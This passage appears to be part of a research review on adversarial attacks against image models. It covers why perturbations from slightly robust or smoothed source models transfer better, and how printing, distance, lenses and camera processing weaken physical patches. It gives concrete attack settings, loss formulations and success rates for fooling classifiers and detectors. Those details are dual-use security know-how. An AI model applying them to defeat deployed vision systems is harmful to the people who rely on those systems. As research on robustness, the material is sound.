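### Slightly robust source models

If ordinary models overlap so little, a better source would be one whose features many other models share. Springer and colleagues looked for such a source among ResNet-50 networks that differed only in how much adversarial training they had received. They randomly picked one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and used each class as the target exactly once. Their attack took 300 small steps and could change each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. At each step it randomly shifted or distorted the image before computing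 the gradient, blurred the gradient, and carried over momentum from earlier steps, all of which tend to help transfer.

The robustness level of a source is the largest perturbation used in its adversarial training, measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. Spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a perturbation of 0.1 changes each colour value by only about 0.07 of one brightness level out of 255. A source trained at this level cannot resist a 16-level attack, so its robustness affects transfer only through the features it has learned and the shape of its loss.

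The table shows the share of altered images that each target model assigned to the target class. The attack used the logit loss, which directly raises the target class's raw score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

| Target model | Ordinary source | Source robustness 0.1 | Source robustness 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
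| MobileNet v2 | 22.9% | 52.5% | 47.2% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

The gain was largest where the ordinary source did worst. The success rate on DenseNet-121 had little room to rise, but the rate on ResNet-50 v2 more than quadrupled, and the rate on CLIP rose from almost nothing to about one in nine, then to one in four. Springer and colleagues report that slight robustness also helped untargeted attacks on every convolutional target.

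The CLIP result fits well with Li and colleagues' finding that robust features remain useful across training methods better than non-robust ones do. If that finding holds, perturbations that rely on somewhat more robust features should also transfer from a classifier trained on labels to a model trained on captions, as they did with CLIP. However, CLIP is only one model, and most attacks on it still failed.

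All the source models were ResNet-50s, because training many robust ImageNet models takes a lot of compute. The target models date from 2021 or earlier, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The experiments also tested the perturbations only in digital image files, without printing or photographing them.

### Why more robustness stops helping

For convolutional targets, transfer success peaked at a source robustness of about 0.1, then fell, including beyond 1. For ViT and CLIP, it peaked at higher source robustness. Springer and colleagues suggest that a more robust source does not use many of the non-robust features that ordinary targets depend on. An attack that follows the source's gradient therefore leaves those features intact, and the target still detects them correctly. Consistent with this explanation, success rises with the source's robustness when the target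 is itself adversarially trained.

The best level of source robustness for transfer also depends on the attack's loss. With the usual cross-entropy loss, success on VGG16 was 9.6% from the ordinary source, 59.4% from the source with robustness 0.1 and 69.3% from the source with robustness 1. With the logit loss, the source with robustness 0.1 did best of the three. Changing the loss changes neither model's features, so the best level must depend partly on how well the attack uses those features.

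Part of the decline may also occur because a very robust source is harder to fool within the same limit, and a perturbation that barely fools its own source is unlikely to fool other models. This could matter for the most robust sources, but it probably doesn't explain a drop at robustness 1, where the attack's limit allows a total change about 24 times as large.

An earlier paper by Springer and colleagues, *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, suggests why slight robustness helps perturbations transfer. If non-robust features respond to small pieces of meaningful things, different ordinary models may rely on different pieces. One might rely heavily on a cat's whiskers and another on the texture of its ears. A perturbation computed on the first would then add hints of whiskers, which would have little effect on the second. A slightly robust source model is harder to fool with a few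 such hints, so the attacker has to add more of the cat, including more of the pieces that other models rely on. Springer and colleagues concluded that robust classifiers should be better sources, though the detailed explanation about whiskers and ears remains a conjecture.

In the same paper, Springer and colleagues rebuilt the CIFAR-10 test images from the features of a chosen model, using the method Ilyas and colleagues had used for their robust dataset. A separate, ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classified 58.3% of the images rebuilt with an ordinary model, 79.9% of those rebuilt with a slightly robust one (robustness 1/16), and 56.3% of those rebuilt at robustness 1. On nine broad ImageNet classes, with a smaller network, the figures were 51.9%, 76.3% and 47.2%. This rise and fall resembles the pattern for adversarial examples. The rebuilding could change a picture visibly, so these results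 show how well one model can use another's features when changes to the image are not limited to a small budget.

### A test of shared representations

A targeted attack can succeed by moving a handful of features that happen to decide the answer. To find out whether slightly robust sources share more than that, Springer and colleagues aimed at a model's whole internal description of an image instead of at a class. They chose ten images as goals and 990 others as starting points. For each pair they altered the starting image, again by at most 16 levels, until its last-layer activations in the source model were as close as possible to those of the goal image:

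$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le 16/255} \; \| F_{rep}(x) - F_{rep}(y_0 + \delta) \|_2$$

Here $x$ is the goal image, $y_0$ is the starting image, and $F_{rep}$ is the source model's last layer before the output. They then passed both pictures to a target model and measured the cosine similarity between its last-layer activations for the two. A cosine of 1 means the activations form the same pattern, and 0 means they have nothing in common. They averaged this similarity over all 9,900 pairs.

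On VGG16, the average rose from 0.33 with the ordinary source to 0.53 at robustness 0.1, then fell back to 0.33 at robustness 5. On ViT, it rose from 0.07 to 0.21, then fell to 0.09. On CLIP, it rose from 0.53 to 0.61 at robustness 1, then fell to 0.57. For each target, the average peaked near the robustness at which class-targeted attacks also worked best.

Springer and colleagues conclude that a slightly robust network shares features with every ordinary network they tested, even though the ordinary networks share few with each other. The agreement between the two peaks is good evidence that broad overlap and targeted success go together. The absolute values are harder to interpret. CLIP's activations had a cosine of 0.53 even for the ordinary source, whose targeted attacks on CLIP almost never worked, so CLIP presumably produces fairly similar activations for unrelated pictures. Comparing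 sources on one target is therefore safer than comparing targets with each other.

A more serious difficulty is that the test is itself a transfer attack, which follows the source model's gradient for many steps within a limit. Anything that makes a slightly robust model's gradient more useful to an attacker would therefore improve the result, even if the model has not learned more widely shared features.

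### Smoothness and gradient similarity

Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise and fall to two properties of the source model, one that adversarial training improves and one that it worsens.

A model is smooth if the gradient of its loss changes little as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. They take its largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, and average it over the data. A smaller average means a smoother model. On a smooth model, a direction that raises the loss at the clean image still raises it many steps later. If the model is less smooth, the attacker has to keep changing direction to follow curves in the loss that are specific to that model.

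Gradient similarity compares the source $F$ with the target $G$ at the same clean image. It is the cosine of the angle between their loss gradients:

$$S = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2}$$

If the cosine similarity between two models' input gradients is close to 1, the pixel changes that most increase one model's loss are also those that most increase the other's. If it is 0, the gradient directions are unrelated.

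### The lower bound on transfer

To connect the two properties with transfer, Zhang and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem. In the form that follows from their corrected proof, the probability that an untargeted perturbation transfers is at least

$$(1-\alpha) - (\gamma_F + \gamma_G) - \frac{\epsilon(1+\alpha) - (1-\alpha)\left(c_F - \epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}\right)}{\epsilon - c_G}$$

The first term, $1-\alpha$, is the chance that the perturbation fools the source. The next two, $\gamma_F$ and $\gamma_G$, are the models' error rates on clean images, which count against transfer because both models must first classify the clean image correctly. The fraction is an upper limit on the chance that the target still classifies the image correctly, and $\epsilon$ is the largest total change allowed.

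The fraction is easiest to understand in terms of distance. The term $c_F$ is the minimum distance, over all images, that a perturbation must move an image along the source's gradient to fool the source. A smoother source has a larger $c_F$ because curvature can add less to its loss, so the perturbation must move the image farther along the gradient. Moving any image a distance $c_G$ along the target's gradient is certain to fool the target.

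A perturbation can make less progress along the other model's gradient than along the first's, by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{2-2\underline{S}}$. Here $\underline{S}$ is the lowest cosine similarity between the two models' gradients over the data, and the square root is the distance between two unit vectors with that cosine. If the gradients agree perfectly, no progress is lost. The bound on transfer therefore rises with the smoothness of the source model and with gradient similarity.

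The bound gives no useful guarantee for these models. Zhang and colleagues measured an average gradient similarity of 0.141 between an ordinary ResNet-18 and an ordinary VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Even if this average replaces the lowest value in the bound, the result is $\sqrt{2-0.282} \approx 1.31$, so the possible loss is 1.31 times the length of the perturbation. The bound is then negative even for an attack that always fools the source. Yet the measured rate of untargeted transfer between these architectures was 90.6% at 16 levels. The theorem can help in choosing which properties to measure, but the evidence that they matter has to come from experiments.

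The evidence that smoothness and gradient similarity predict transfer is fairly strong. Across all the source models tested on CIFAR-10, the two together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer success, depending on the target and the perturbation budget. On ImageNette, they accounted for 69% to 85%. Adding the models' clean accuracy and the attack's success on the source improved the fit only slightly. Smoothness mattered more for larger perturbations and similarity for smaller ones, which makes sense because a gradient has little distance over which to change direction in a short step.

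With more adversarial training, smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while gradient similarity declined gradually. A little adversarial training therefore improves smoothness a lot and reduces similarity only slightly, while further training mostly reduces similarity. Transfer to three commercial image-recognition services followed the same pattern. Untargeted success at 16 levels rose from 13%, 54% and 52% with an ordinary source model to 24%, 60% and 83% with a lightly trained one, then fell to 16%, 53% and 60% with a more robust one. An earlier large study by Mao and colleagues found no strong link between adversarial training and transfer in such settings, which Zhang and colleagues dispute. Zhang and colleagues compared light and heavy adversarial training separately, which would reveal an effect that an average over both could hide.

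Zhang and colleagues suggest that gradient similarity declines because adversarial examples mostly lie outside the range of natural images, so a model trained on them learns from different data than its targets did. They tested other kinds of training that alter the data, such as blending pairs of images or softening the labels, and all of them lowered gradient similarity on CIFAR-10. Label smoothing replaces a label of 100% "dog" with, say, 90% "dog" and a little of everything else. It made the models smoother, but untargeted success on VGG16 at 16 levels still fell from 90.6% to between 63% and 66%, so smoothness alone is not enough for good transfer.

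### Better sources without adversarial training

If smoothness and similarity are what matter for transfer, adversarial training should be unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained source models without it, using methods that discourage steep or unstable solutions. Input-gradient regularization penalizes the size of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, and Jacobian regularization penalizes the gradients of the model's raw outputs. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) instead looks for network weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change to them.

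The table gives targeted success for one target model on each dataset. The sources were ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette.

| Training of the source | VGG16, CIFAR-10, 8 levels | MobileNet v2, ImageNette, 16 levels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.7% | 19.5% |
| Light adversarial training | 52.4% | 88.3% |
| Input-gradient regularization | 62.8% | 86.9% |
| Jacobian regularization | 69.6% | 79.5% |
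| SAM | 65.7% | 52.4% |
| SAM and input-gradient regularization | 75.7% | 93.5% |
| SAM and Jacobian regularization | 77.6% | 83.1% |

On CIFAR-10, all of these alternatives beat light adversarial training. On ImageNette, only one did for this target, and SAM alone was far behind. Zhang and colleagues argue that the combinations succeed because the penalties on pixel gradients make the source model smoother, while SAM makes its gradients more similar to those of other models. The CIFAR-10 measurements agree with this explanation. Average gradient similarity to an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141 for an ordinary source model, 0.196 for one trained with SAM, and 0.219 for one trained with SAM and Jacobian regularization.

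Untargeted attacks from a ViT trained with SAM also transferred better than those from an ordinary ViT, succeeding 41% to 75% of the time across six convolutional networks, compared with 24% to 50%. But the ordinary ViT was pretrained on a larger dataset and then trained on heavily altered images, while the SAM version was trained from scratch without either. The improvement could come from SAM, the simpler data, or both.

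These sources show that an attacker doesn't need adversarial training, but they don't show that robust features are unnecessary. A penalty on the pixel gradient discourages a model from relying on anything that a small pixel change can reverse, and in Goh's formula for weighted sums, a larger gradient lowers robustness. Models trained with such penalties are therefore probably slightly robust. Zhang and colleagues found that these models' gradients align unusually well with those of adversarially trained models. SAM is the better test of whether an attacker needs robust features, since it doesn't directly reward resistance to changes in the image.

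### Telling the explanations apart

The two accounts explain the decline at high robustness in nearly the same way. If a classifier adds up weighted features, its gradient is a weighted sum of those features' gradients. When adversarial training removes the classifier's non-robust features, it also removes their contribution to the gradient, which becomes less similar to an ordinary model's.

Researchers disagree about why perturbations transfer better when the source model is slightly robust. According to Springer and colleagues, slight robustness increases the source's overlap with other models. According to Zhang and colleagues, even slight robustness reduces the overlap a little, but the source also becomes smoother, which more than makes up for the loss. The two groups measured overlap differently. Springer and colleagues compared activations after 300 steps of attack, and Zhang and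 colleagues compared gradients at the clean image. A smoother source could increase the overlap in activations even while the overlap in gradients declines.

Smoothing the attack instead of the model would help decide between these explanations because it leaves the source's features unchanged, but existing results are mixed. Springer and colleagues' attack already included random distortions and a blurred gradient, and using the slightly robust source still nearly doubled its success on VGG16. In the ViT experiments, however, an attack with random distortions and momentum on an ordinary source beat a plain attack on the SAM version for all six targets, by 60.7% to 48.4% on one of them.

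Tests with small perturbations can miss effects that appear with larger ones. On ImageNette, light adversarial training left targeted success on VGG16 unchanged at 2.1% for perturbations of 4 levels, but raised it from 33.6% to 84.7% at 16 levels. One would expect this result if smoothness matters over long distances, but also if the attack works through more robust features, which take a larger change to reverse.

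Robust features make the SAM results harder to explain. At 4 levels on CIFAR-10, targeted attacks made with SAM models succeeded on VGG16 25.2% of the time, compared with 18.6% for models with light adversarial training and 12.7% for models with ordinary training. Measuring how well SAM models resist very small perturbations would show whether they are slightly robust. If they are not, something other than robust features must also be able to improve transfer.

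In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept the source model fixed and varied the architecture that learned from its perturbations. Another check would vary the source (ordinary, slightly robust, regularized, or SAM-trained) and measure how much a new classifier learns from each source's relabelled images. If shared features cause transfer, the classifier should learn most from the sources whose perturbations transfer best. If it learned equally little from two equally smooth sources whose perturbations transferred very differently, neither shared features nor smoothness would fully explain transfer.

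## What printing and cameras do to a pattern

A printed pattern can fail even against the model the attacker used to compute it. The model's features are the same in that case, so the failure must come from changes to the image during printing or photography.

*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (Biton, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how large this loss can be. It computed patches against two detectors, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN, for five objects: a car, a stop sign, a bottle, a cup and a potted plant. The patches were meant to lower the confidence, between 0 and 1, that a detector gives each object it finds. Average confidence was 0.97 without a patch and 0.66 with a patch pasted into the image by software. It was 0.90 when the same patches were printed as stickers and attached to the objects, so the stickers lost more than three quarters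 of the effect.

The loss occurred even though the printer was a professional machine costing about $35,000 and the same camera took the pictures for making and testing the patches. But the average combines very different results. On YOLOv3, the digital patch lowered confidence in the cup from 0.97 to 0.24, while the sticker lowered it to 0.58, a drop about half as large. Confidence in the potted plant was 0.81 without a patch and 0.87 with the sticker, so the sticker failed to lower it. The experiment shows that the loss can be severe, but it gives a poor estimate of the usual loss because it tested only five objects and included no blank sticker for comparison.

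Biton and colleagues photographed three printed patches with a stereo camera, an iPhone 16 and a dashboard camera, and compared the photographs with the original files. On average, 99.34% of the pixels differed. This percentage doesn't show how much the pixels changed or whether the detector responds to them, since a pixel counts as changed whether it moves by one brightness level or by two hundred. Even when they photographed an unchanged scene repeatedly at 30-second intervals, 78.26% of the pixels differed from one picture to the next. The largest change to any pixel value is somewhat more informative. It averaged 221 levels out of 255 between the files and the photographs, compared with 75 between repeated pictures, though a slight misalignment at a sharp edge could also produce a large value. The lens, the sensor and the image signal processor all affected the photographs, so the 99.34%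 can't be attributed to printing alone.

### Colours a printer cannot reach

Shrestha and colleagues printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it and compared each scanned colour with the original in the file. The median difference was 14.4 on a standard scale where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. The colours also came out 46% less saturated on average.

Printing weakens patterns that rely on vivid colours, especially if the printer turns two clearly different colours into similar ones. A pattern of light and dark areas should be affected less. *TRAP* (2026), which describes patch attacks on robot-control models, reports that patches optimized only digitally generally stop working once printed. It attributes the failure to colour distortion from the printer, camera and lighting, and corrects for this distortion with a small network that predicts the resulting colours.

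Limiting an attack to colours the printer can produce may reduce its success very little. Shrestha and colleagues optimized two sets of decals with identical settings, one restricted to printable colours they had measured and the other to an evenly spaced digital palette. They ran each optimization three times and tested the decals in simulated aerial images. The printable colours clearly raised the success rate on three of six segmentation models (models that label every pixel), on one from 65.5% to 77.5%. They lowered it from 55.3% to 43.4% on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its classes from a text prompt.

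The choice of hues seems to matter more than the range of colours. Three random palettes with the same number of colours, and roughly the same lightness and saturation, gave success rates of 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6% on one model. Each palette had only one optimization run, but the spread was about three times what Shrestha and colleagues found between repeated runs with a single palette. Printing therefore weakens a pattern mainly by changing colours it already depends on, rather than by limiting the palette.

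### How distance blends fine detail

An object of width $L$ at distance $d$ spans about $fL/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the camera's focal length measured in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a patch 20 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels at 2 metres and 20 at 10 metres. If the patch is 300 dots across, each pixel at 10 metres averages a block of 15 by 15 dots, so red and green dots side by side blend into a single muddy colour.

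Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, study this loss in patches that hide people from detectors. They build each patch from irregular areas of uniform colour, called superpixels, which survive the rescaling caused by distance better than single dots do. But a patch that is too coarse fails to fool the model. In digital tests against the detector YOLOv2, patches with fewer than about 1,000 superpixels worked poorly. Their performance improved sharply at around 1,000 and stayed level up to 4,000.

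For physical tests, Bagley and colleagues showed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities, with the camera 2 to 9 metres away. Using a screen let them swap patches without moving anything and ruled out printing as a cause of lost effectiveness. The optimized patches, including those made of superpixels, generally weakened with distance, although the results varied widely. They also ran physical tests on detectors they had not used to make the patches, but the results were "not good enough to be reported", even though the same patches had transferred well to some of these detectors in digital tests. Presumably, the patches lost so much of their effect when captured by the camera that little was left to transfer.

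Printed patches also weaken with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested one with an iPhone 16 Pro. The detector's average precision, which combines how many objects it finds with how many of its detections are correct, rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 metres. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a decal seen from almost directly above succeeded in 69.1% of views from 19 to 30 metres but only 3.6% of views from 50 to 63 metres. An unoptimized decal of the same size had almost no effect at any height, so the optimized pattern itself became less effective as height increased.

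Distance also makes the object itself harder to detect, which can help the attacker. Biton and colleagues projected patches onto a model car 33 centimetres long, optimizing each patch under the same conditions in which they tested it. The median reduction in the detector's confidence was 0.65% at half a metre, 15.91% at one metre and 76.53% at one and a half metres. Beyond that, the detector missed the car even without a patch. The attack's success at a given distance therefore depends on how much both the pattern and the object have degraded, and the object can degrade faster.

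### Lens blur and sensor noise

A lens spreads each point of light into a small spot, whose shape depends on where the point lies in the frame. *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations* (2023) points out that the resulting blur matters more for distant objects, which cover fewer pixels. If the spot is Gaussian with a standard deviation of one pixel, the blur almost erases a pixel-level perturbation but barely changes a large shape. Smooth stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels keep a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2/p^2}$ of their contrast, which is 0.7% for $p=2$, 29% for $p=4$, and 93% for $p=16$.

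One pixel of blur is realistic. *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2016) printed and scanned an image to see how the process changed it, then simulated the path from print to file. The scan had about one pixel of blur in one direction and half a pixel in the other, even though scanning avoids the blur that distance and a shaking hand can add to a photo.

Bold patterns contain some fine detail too, because every sharp edge does. In *BlurNet*, Raju and Lipasti (2019) found that the black and white stickers Eykholt and colleagues had designed for stop signs added high-frequency signals, meaning rapid changes from one point to the next, to the output of a road-sign classifier's first layer. They proposed blurring that output as a defence. A soft lens might also weaken such stickers, though it blurs the picture before it reaches the classifier rather than the first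 layer's output.

Sensor noise has two main parts. Light arrives in random amounts, which causes shot noise, and the electronics add read noise. In the model used by *A Physically-Grounded Attack and Adaptive Defense Framework for Real-World Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2026), a pixel that receives a signal $s$ has a noise variance of about

$$k s + \sigma^2$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the shot noise and $\sigma$ is the typical size of the read noise. Ten times as much light makes the contrast of a printed pattern ten times as large, but it makes the shot noise only about three times as large. Noise is therefore worst for faint patterns in dim light. Fine patterns suffer more than broad ones if the model needs each small detail separately, since random errors partly cancel over a large area.

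*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* found that a large, high-contrast printed patch became less effective as the light grew stronger. Brighter light reduces camera noise, so the patch should have worked better if noise were the main problem. Bright light also makes a person easier to detect and can cause glare, so noise was probably a minor factor for this patch.

Patterns that survive one of these losses often survive others. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) computed perturbations on DenseNet-121, designed to resist only random noise, and tested them on ResNet-34. They also survived blur, rotation and JPEG compression better than ordinary perturbations did. All the transformations were digital, and none changed colour.

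### Inside the image signal processor

The ISP usually applies a fixed sequence of steps. *FreqAdapt* (2026) lists demosaicing, white balance, colour correction, tone mapping, denoising and sharpening among them, and notes that errors can accumulate from one step to the next. Different steps harm different patterns, and some can strengthen a pattern.

**Demosaicing**, which fills in the two missing colours at each point, mainly harms detail about one pixel wide. On a common type of sensor, the red and blue points lie in alternate columns. If vertical black and white stripes one pixel wide line up with these columns, all the red points may fall on white stripes and all the blue points on black ones. Simple demosaicing then produces a mostly orange area. If the camera moves enough to shift the image sideways by one pixel, the same stripes turn blue. Lens blur usually removes most detail this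 fine before it reaches the sensor, but how the rest appears depends on the exact alignment and on how the ISP fills in the missing colours.

**Denoising** smooths out small, rapid variations by local averaging and is designed to preserve strong edges. A high-contrast patch with large areas of colour therefore mostly survives, unlike a faint pixel-level perturbation.

**White balance** multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors. It preserves shapes and fine detail but shifts every colour, which harms patterns that depend on a particular hue. Cameras often choose the factors from the picture, so the background or a large patch of one colour can affect the colours in the result.

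**Tone mapping** fits a wide range of brightness into the narrower range of an ordinary image file. A simple version raises each value between 0 and 1 to the power 1/2.2. This turns a difference of 0.01 into about 0.023 near a brightness of 0.05, but into about 0.005 near 0.9. The curve strengthens a faint pattern in the shadows and halves it in the highlights, and another manufacturer's curve may change it differently. Large contrasts survive these differences better. Kurakin and colleagues found that simple changes in brightness and contrast undid few perturbations, which suggests that moderate differences in tone do limited harm, although their changes applied evenly to the whole picture.

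**Sharpening** exaggerates differences between neighbouring areas. It can strengthen a perturbation that survived the earlier steps, but it cannot restore detail the sensor never recorded.

Some researchers have used this processing as a defence. According to *RAWild* (2026), *All You Need is RAW* (2021) converts an image back into estimated raw sensor data and reprocesses it with a learned ISP to remove adversarial perturbations.

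### One classifier behind four ISPs

Tests that compare whole cameras change the lens, the sensor and the ISP together. In *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021) isolated the ISP. They showed 1,000 ImageNet images on a monitor, recorded raw data with one camera, and passed the same data through four ISPs, each followed by a ResNet-101 classifier. Two were commercial hardware, the Movidius Myriad 2 and the ARM Mali C71. The other two were simple programs, one that only demosaics and one that also applies a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but keeps edges.

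The hardware ISPs do not provide gradients, so Phan and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate each one. An imitation whose output looked right to a person was often not good enough. In one example, a perturbation computed through such a network was meant to make the classifier label a snowbird as a Shetland sheepdog, but the classifier still labeled it a snowbird when the image came from the real ISP. Evidently, two ISPs can produce nearly identical pictures and still process a perturbation differently. Phan and colleagues solved the problem by training the imitation further on perturbed images.

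The table shows how often each perturbation worked. The rows give the ISP used to compute it, and the columns give the ISP that processed the image in the test.

| Attacked ISP | Myriad 2 | Mali C71 | Bilateral filter | Demosaicing only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myriad 2 | 93.5% | 28.4% | 31.3% | 39.7% |
| Mali C71 | 34.3% | 94.4% | 14.5% | 18.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 29.8% | 18.9% | 97.3% | 94.3% |
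| Demosaicing only | 25.2% | 23.3% | 40.4% | 98.2% |

When the row and column are the same ISP, the figure is the share of images classified as the chosen wrong class. Elsewhere, it is the share classified as any wrong class, which is an easier test. The drop from 93.5% on the Myriad to 28.4% on the Mali therefore understates how much of the targeted effect disappeared. The perturbations still had some effect on the Mali, where the classifier's confidence changed by more than 0.15 for 50.6% of the images perturbed for the Myriad.

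Between the two simple ISPs, perturbations computed with the bilateral filter worked without it 94.3% of the time, but those computed without the filter worked with it only 40.4% of the time. The first kind probably had to be strong or coarse enough to pass through the filter, so removing the filter did no harm. The second kind could include small variations that the filter then smoothed away. If this is right, it is better to compute a pattern for whichever of two cameras removes more detail, but the hardware ISPs show no such simple ordering.

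These results separate camera transfer from model transfer more clearly than any test with a phone app could, because the classifier stayed the same. A lack of shared features between models therefore cannot explain the failures. *Revisiting Adversarial Patches for Designing Camera-Agnostic Attacks against Person Detection*, by Wei, Wang and colleagues, likewise attributes the instability and poor reproducibility of physical attacks to neglect of the camera.

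In the ISP test, Phan and colleagues added the perturbation directly to the raw sensor data after the camera had taken the picture. The perturbation never passed through a lens, and it could change the value at each point on the sensor. Nobody can control these values so precisely with a printed pattern placed in the scene. The table therefore shows what ISPs do to faint, pixel-level changes, and their effect on a large printed patch would probably be smaller.

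### Perturbations for a single ISP or lens

Phan and colleagues also designed perturbations to work with one ISP and fail with the others, by minimizing

$$L\big(f(x+\delta),\,t\big) + \sum_i L\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)$$

within a limit on the size of $\delta$. Here $x$ is the raw image, $f$ is the attacked ISP followed by the classifier, and each $f_i$ is another ISP followed by the classifier. The loss $L$ is small when the output matches the second item in the brackets. The first term therefore pushes the attacked system towards the wrong class $t$, and the remaining terms keep the other systems' answers as they were.

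The perturbations produced the chosen class on the attacked ISP for 92.2% to 98.2% of images and caused errors on any other ISP for at most 4.8%. Between the two simple ISPs, the error rate was 0.0% in both directions, so a single smoothing filter was enough to determine whether an attack worked. The four ISPs rendered the same raw perturbation in visibly different ways. In one example, the Mali suppressed it in a dark region where the others did not.

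In a second experiment, Phan and colleagues did the same for lenses, this time with the perturbation in the displayed scene. They compared a commercial Fujinon lens with a simple three-element acrylic lens, using the Mali ISP for both. They allowed changes of 20 levels out of 255, instead of the usual 8, to make up for what is lost during capture. Perturbations made for the Fujinon lens succeeded with it 90.7% of the time and caused errors with the acrylic lens 4.5% of the time. For perturbations made for the acrylic lens, the corresponding figures were 91.5% and 5.2%. The perturbations had distinctive frequency patterns, and Phan and colleagues think they exploit the levels of detail that each lens transmits well.

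The experiment shows that differences between lenses can determine whether a perturbation works, even when it reaches the camera as light. The low figures do not measure how often an ordinary pattern fails when someone changes the lens, because these perturbations were optimized to fail on the other lens. The camera also stood on a tripod, directly facing a monitor.

Cameras can also make a perturbation stronger. Phan and colleagues attacked a classifier that had been adversarially trained against changes of up to 16 levels. They kept the perturbation on the monitor within that limit and still reached a success rate of up to 58.2%, compared with the 26.6% that the classifier's developers had reported for digital attacks. The ISP had amplified the perturbation, so the change in the classifier's input exceeded the 16 levels used in training.

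## Optimizing patterns for unknown cameras

If a camera's lens and ISP can determine whether a pattern works, an attacker can try to include them in the optimization. The attacker simulates what happens to the pattern between the printer and the model, and keeps changing the pattern until it still works in the simulation. This approach involves no theory about which features the pattern uses.

### What simulation can and cannot cover

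Expectation over transformation (EOT) covers only the disturbances that someone thought to simulate. Capturing the true range of physical conditions would have required a perfect model of the physics, so Athalye and colleagues used an approximation. For their 3D-printed objects, they varied the distance, pose, background and brightness, added noise, and multiplied each colour channel by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. They included the colour factors to imitate printing errors, but the factors also cover moderate changes in white balance. They did not simulate demosaicing, denoising, sharpening or a curved tone mapping. According to *Physical Adversarial Examples for Multi-Camera Systems* (2023), most later versions of EOT use similar transformations, with changes in brightness and contrast plus geometric changes such as rotation and shear.

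A missing item can matter a great deal. *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) tested this with Deeplab v2, a segmentation model that can process the same picture at several sizes. The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels. The table shows the share of its clean-image performance that the model kept, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

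| Size used to compute the perturbation | Tested at half size | Tested at three-quarter size | Tested at full size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 18.0% | 99.5% | 100.0% |
| Three-quarter | 92.0% | 17.9% | 79.0% |
| Full | 96.9% | 89.9% | 15.5% |
| All three together | 20.0% | 20.4% | 16.8% |

A perturbation computed at half size did no harm at full size, although the network and its weights were the same. Including all three sizes in the optimization almost removed the problem.

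The paper found the same with other disturbances. JPEG compression, blur, random colour changes and greyscale conversion each protected the model well against an attack optimized without them. Averaging the attack over random versions of one disturbance removed most of the protection that disturbance gave. But perturbations optimized for JPEG compression or blur still did poorly against colour changes or greyscale conversion. Perturbations optimized for greyscale conversion transferred best to the other disturbances, but the paper does not establish why.

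These were faint digital perturbations, so a large printed patch would probably lose less. Still, the paper cites a similar result by Lu and colleagues with printed traffic signs. A sign made from photographs taken at half a metre fooled a detector at that distance but not at one and a half metres, and the reverse held for a sign made from photographs taken at one and a half metres.

Athalye and colleagues found that simulating a wider range of disturbances generally requires a larger perturbation. In their survey of physical attacks, Wang and colleagues report that simulating complex bending can make a patch harder to optimize and sometimes less effective, both digitally and in print. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, added simulated weather when optimizing patches against an aerial vehicle detector. The simulated weather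 did not reliably help and sometimes made the patches worse. Their digital tests also did not predict which design would work best once printed. Strips placed around the vehicle worked best in image files, but a patch on the roof worked best in print.

### Optimizing through a real camera

An attacker can also learn the disturbances from data instead of listing them. According to Wang and colleagues, Jan and colleagues trained a cycleGAN, a network that translates one kind of image into another, to imitate the change from digital image to photograph.

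Biton and colleagues optimized a patch physically instead of in simulation. They repeatedly projected it onto an object, photographed it and updated it, so the optimization included the effects of the room and the camera. Using one lens of a stereo camera, they reduced YOLOv3's confidence to 0.16 for a toy car and 0.15 for a cup. With printed stickers of digitally optimized patches, confidence was 0.96 for the car and 0.65 for the cup.

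When both lenses were used and the higher confidence was counted, the projected patches reduced it only to 0.59 and 0.53. Taking the higher of two scores favours the detector, which explains part of the difference. But the two lenses are side by side on the same camera, so the result gives little reason to expect success with a different camera.

Biton and colleagues also tested their patches on detectors they had not used to optimize them. They started from two existing attacks, DPatch and NAP, and compared digital patches tested in image files with patches optimized and tested through the projector and camera. The table gives the average reduction in confidence separately for the source detector and the unseen ones.

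| Attack and source detector | Source, digital | Source, real camera | Unseen, digital | Unseen, real camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPatch, YOLOv3 | 27% | 85% | 18% | 22% |
| NAP, Faster R-CNN | 30% | 64% | 41% | 49% |

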